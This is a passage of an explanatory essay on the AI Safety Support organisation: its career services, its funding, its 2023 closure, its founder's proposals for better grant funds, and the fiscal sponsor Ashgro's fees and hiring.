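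If every applicant follows Hepburn's advice, reviewers will probably choose better people, but they will reject just as many. *On revolutionary love in AI safety* describes a panel that answered complaints about selectivity with tips for standing out, without explaining why there were so few places. The essay also describes a student who spent more than two hours applying for a university club's introductory course. After being rejected, the student lost interest in AI safety and went into ordinary machine learning engineering, a loss the club's reviewers had no reason to take into account.

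People with strong CVs have difficulty too. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports on interviews with people moving into the field from technology, law, policy and other professions. Thirteen of them, with an average of 15 years' experience, called it the most complicated career change they had made. They had applied for jobs before, and some had spent decades close to hiring, so they must have lacked more than practice at writing applications.

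## The closure of AI Safety Support and the work at Ashgro

AISS continued its career calls after Linsefors left in 2021 and added services the founders had not originally planned. In December 2021 a health coach, Shay, announced in *Free health coaching for anyone working on AI safety* that a partnership with AISS, made possible by a donation, would let her see many more clients. They could ask for help with sleep, stress, focus, diet or exercise. Shay is not a doctor and did not offer diagnoses, but one client who had had fatigue and joint problems for about two years wrote that she had helped them work out what was wrong after doctors had barely helped.

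AISS provided fiscal sponsorship through its legal entity, an Australian charity called AI Safety Support Ltd, which was supporting several projects by mid-2023. One researcher had talked with AISS about getting it approved to sponsor UK work visas within a year or two.

In January 2023 Hepburn announced aisafety.training, a public database of courses, conferences and other events. Staff at AI Safety Support (AISS) had kept the list privately for some time and used it in career calls, according to the organisation's *Announcing aisafety.training*. The public version showed application deadlines and a timeline of programmes, so newcomers could find courses without relying on word of mouth, and organisers could avoid clashing dates. According to *AISafety.world is a map of the AIS ecosystem*, a volunteer known as plex built the site from AISS's data.

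The database continued after AISS closed. Its maintainers merged its newsletter with that of a similar site and put the combined listings on AISafety.com, which *AISafety.com resources for AI Safety* describes as a "list-of-lists". The listings now also show what a programme costs or pays and how experienced applicants should be. The maintainers look for new entries twice a week. *About us* puts the running cost of the whole site at about $100,000 a year, which pays for one full-time and one part-time employee.

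### Evidence of AISS's effect

AISS published no figures on how many of the people it advised went on to work in AI safety. Testimony about its work comes mostly from replies to the closure notice, where people are unlikely to complain. One user had found the fiscal sponsorship, health coaching, newsletter and Slack workspace "super helpful". Another wrote that AISS had mattered most to people without connections to the field's inner circle, who needed a friendly person to explain how things worked.

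In late 2021, Hepburn was holding calls with two new people a week, a pace that would have reached about 100 people a year. A follow-up email a year later could have shown how many had found work, but not how many would have found it without the call, since people who book a careers call are already looking for a way into the field.

Some critics doubted that the field should be growing so fast. *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (Kidd, 2023) answered them for MATS, a programme that trains young alignment researchers under experienced mentors. The critics feared that such programmes were producing more researchers than there were jobs, that some trainees would end up making AI more capable instead of safer, and that naive or deferential newcomers would lower the standard of thinking. Hepburn commented only to ask for links to the criticism. A later essay, *AI safety undervalues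 founders*, mentions an influential 2022 memo that warned of dilution. It adds that the leading AI companies have since doubled or tripled in size each year, apparently without worrying about dilution.

Kidd responded to the concern about jobs by pointing to three former participants who had started teams or organisations that were hiring, and expected more funders to arrive. Kidd answered the concern about capabilities by saying that most participants were already graduate students in machine learning or a related subject and would probably have worked on AI regardless. MATS also paid them much less than an industry internship would. Kidd estimated that one more safety researcher was worth five to ten more capabilities researchers, and thought it very unlikely that a cohort would produce even one to five more capabilities researchers. On those figures, the worst case would cancel out the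 work of at most one safety researcher per cohort, but this conclusion depends heavily on the ratio, which is a guess. MATS had participants write a plan after a month explaining which danger their research addressed and how it would help, to discourage deference.

Most of these answers depend on MATS choosing whom to admit, so AISS, which would talk to anyone, could not use them. It could reply that its callers had already decided to try, and that a frank conversation might discourage people unsuited to research. The shortage of jobs is harder to answer, because advice doesn't create paid places. Within three months of Kidd's post, AISS had run out of money and closed.

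### Three grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $200,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, for general support of AISS. Rethink Charity was to receive the money on AISS's behalf. In the fund's S-Process rounds, several recommenders estimate how much good additional money would do at each organisation. The process favours applicants that at least one recommender is excited about over those that all recommenders mildly like.

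The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), part of EA Funds, granted a further $25,000 to cover six months of Hepburn's salary (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *July 2021*, 2021). Evan Hubinger, who wrote the entry on the grant, thought Hepburn was doing good work and would have been disappointed to see him take a day job, but had no strong view on what he should do next. The grant was meant to support Hepburn whatever happened to AISS, which had an "unclear future". Hubinger did not explain why its future was unclear, but Linsefors left at around this time.

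The FTX Future Fund, financed by the owners of a cryptocurrency exchange, awarded AISS another $200,000. The fund collapsed when the exchange went bankrupt in November 2022. The EA Forum's entry on AISS records the money as received by July 2022 but cites only the fund's own list of grants, so it is unclear whether AISS got the full amount. Open Philanthropy, another grant-maker, later recommended $753,162 to help individuals change careers after losing Future Fund support, but did not name them.

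If the Future Fund paid in full, the three grants total $425,000, or about $140,000 a year between mid-2020 and mid-2023. Smaller donations would have added to this, but it was a modest budget for the four people who worked there by late 2022.

### The closure

On 30 July 2023 Hepburn announced that AISS, which had already been inactive for a while, was on "an indefinite pause". He kept the notice short because he expected that he would never post anything if he waited to write a longer explanation. He called it a pause because AISS might reopen one day, possibly under somebody else. Lack of funding was one reason for the decision but not the only one, and he was not looking for offers. The Australian charity would go on supporting its other projects.

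One commenter asked what the other factors were. Another believed the cause was "100%" lack of funding, and added that a project is hard to restart because people who don't get paid move on. When a third person asked Hepburn whether he had burnt out or run out of funds, he said yes to both.

AISS had applied to the LTFF again and ran out of money while waiting for a decision. A few days after announcing the closure, Hepburn learned that the fund had not decided because it was short of money. He believed it would already have rejected the application if it had fallen below the fund's normal standard. Some weeks earlier, he had spoken to a donor who could have funded AISS for a year. The donor hesitated mainly because the LTFF had not decided, and assumed that the fund had plenty of money and must therefore have concerns about AISS. If Hepburn had known why the fund was delayed, he could have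 told the donor, who might then have funded AISS and left the LTFF with one fewer application.

Hepburn wrote that by then even full funding would have kept him at AISS only until the next renewal, because he did not want to be an applicant again. The commenter who blamed money was right about how the trouble began, but the long wait had since worn Hepburn out.

### Hepburn's ideas for a better fund

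In *Uncommon career advice*, Hepburn described losing sleep over the decision and worrying about when he could politely send another reminder. He concluded that certainty matters more than speed. He would rather expect an answer in 90 days and get it on day 85 than expect it in 30 days and get it on day 35. Average response times are little help, because once the average has passed, the answer could come the next day or several months later. If he applied again, he would set his own deadline and withdraw the application the day after.

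He also thought that funders should treat renewals differently from new applications, because someone who gets a written refusal after a year of work on a project feels as if a manager they have never met has fired them. He believed funders should pay for a whole project or reject it, rather than test it by giving it less than it needs. He cited the region-beta paradox, in which people often stay in a mediocre situation longer than in a bad one because only the bad one makes them act.

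Hepburn's own fund would run in rounds. Applications and donations would open and close together, for example after 90 days, leaving reviewers with a fixed budget and a fixed set of projects to rank. They would have no reason to wait for a better application or more money. They would promise decisions by a date that was "embarrassingly achievable", then publish how much applicants had requested and how much the fund had paid out. If applicants requested $3 million and the fund paid out $1 million, everyone would see a $2 million shortfall. Hepburn hoped that rejected applicants would then help to raise money. But unless the fund also published its ranking, they would not know how close they had come, and even the applicant ranked last could blame the shortage.

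A fund manager objected that some of the LTFF's most valuable grants need a very quick answer, while other applications take a long time to assess. Hepburn accepted this and proposed separate funds for separate needs, which would cost more. He admired Lightspeed Grants, a funding round that had given applicants a clear decision date and managed its delays well, and asked why nobody had repeated it. The head of Lightcone, which ran it, replied that the round had distributed about $10 million and taken roughly eight months of staff time. Lightcone would need about $500,000 a year to continue. That is about 5% of what the round distributed, but a funder would have to provide it before any grants were made.

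At one point Hepburn was beginning to think that the LTFF did more harm than good. He had heard from people who had received its money and still found the process so unpleasant that they gave up their projects rather than reapply. He recognised that his sample had changed, since people with bad experiences had been contacting him after the closure. He later settled on the milder view that the fund should not close, because it did good that nobody else was trying to do, but that nobody designing a fund from scratch would build it that way.

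The LTFF had once worked much as he wanted. Asya Bergal, who became its chair in February 2021, recalled in *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund* that it used to hold three rounds a year with about 50 applications each. Bergal pushed for rolling applications, which the fund adopted shortly before it paid Hepburn's salary. LTFF (2025) announced a return to rounds, with a first deadline of 15 February 2025. There is no evidence that Hepburn's criticism influenced the decision.

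### How Ashgro handles a grant

A commenter on the closure notice described Ashgro as Hepburn's new project, so he was probably working on it by about the time AISS closed. Ashgro specialises in fiscal sponsorship, one of the services AISS had offered. It is a separate non-profit corporation in Delaware, and no public document shows that it took over AISS's contracts or assets. It is not known when Hepburn became chief executive. The latest evidence that he holds the post is a job notice from late 2025, which names the chief executive only as "JJ".

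Donor-advised funds, the accounts through which donors direct gifts to charity, will give only to US public charities, and some private foundations have the same rule. Suppose one of these foundations wants to give $200,000 to two AI policy researchers who have no charity of their own. The researchers first make an agreement with Ashgro. According to Ashgro's *FAQs*, their project then legally becomes part of Ashgro, and the project's leader becomes an Ashgro employee.

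The foundation then pays Ashgro, which keeps a fee, usually between 5% and 10%, depending on the project's size, staff and complexity. At 8%, Ashgro would take $16,000 and hold the other $184,000 for the project. The project's leader can check the balance online. Ashgro pays the researchers' salaries, on which they owe income tax. When the researchers want to spend money on travel or computing, Ashgro's staff check that charity rules allow it, and ask a lawyer if necessary. The staff also do the accounts and file the tax returns.

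Ashgro says its staff have had to solve problems such as why a set of grants had not arrived and how the project could pay its bills in the meantime. They have also had to invoice the UK government and work out how much tax to withhold from prize money.

The researchers gain access to funders who could not otherwise pay them, and they avoid the expense of setting up a charity. In return, they pay the fee and give up their legal independence. They can't campaign for a political candidate and can do only limited lobbying. A charity of their own would face similar restrictions, but Ashgro's projects all share one lobbying limit. Sponsorship also becomes worse value as a project grows. At the same rates, an organisation receiving $2 million a year would pay $100,000 to $200,000, enough to employ an administrator. Ashgro therefore recommends its service to projects that are small or may be temporary.

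The fee spares Hepburn some of the difficulties he had at AISS. Ashgro's operations team gets most of its income from the projects it serves, so its survival doesn't depend on any single funding application. But the projects rely on grants and donations, often from the same few funders, and if that funding fell, Ashgro's income would fall too. To earn $500,000 from fees, Ashgro has to attract $5 million to $10 million in project funding.

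Ashgro's website features projects including AI Safety Info, which answers the public's questions about AI risk, and the research group Timaeus. Plex, who built aisafety.training and coordinates AI Safety Info, credits Ashgro with working out how to pay a team spread around the world. Jesse Hoogland, the executive director of Timaeus, praises "JJ and the team" for quick replies and their knowledge of non-profit operations. Ashgro chose these testimonials, but both come from people who run projects and know its work first-hand. For more examples, Ashgro refers readers to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 recommendations. In that round, Ashgro had the same role that Rethink Charity had for AISS in 2021.

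### Hiring at Ashgro

The late-2025 notice was for an operations associate, and much of the selection process fits Hepburn's earlier views on applications. The first form is also a work test, and Ashgro removes applicants' names before anyone reviews it. Legal or financial experience is welcome but not required. Candidates who pass have a half-hour interview with a small task, then separate interviews of one to two hours with their future manager and with Hepburn. They then spend two to three hours on real work with the manager over a shared screen, and Ashgro checks their references.

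Interviews and supervised work take four and a half to seven and a half hours per finalist, so the written test still has to eliminate most applicants. Ashgro also rejects any application that it is reasonably sure contains AI-written text, however good the rest is. Successful applicants can expect an offer within six to eight weeks.

Ashgro also hosts The Fund For AI Safety, which would collect donations for research and other projects to prevent existential risks from AI. Its donation page describes it as "coming soon". Esben Kran, a supporter, said its founders were among those who had supported researchers the longest. Kran did not name them, and although the description would fit Hepburn, it is unclear whether Hepburn was one of the founders.
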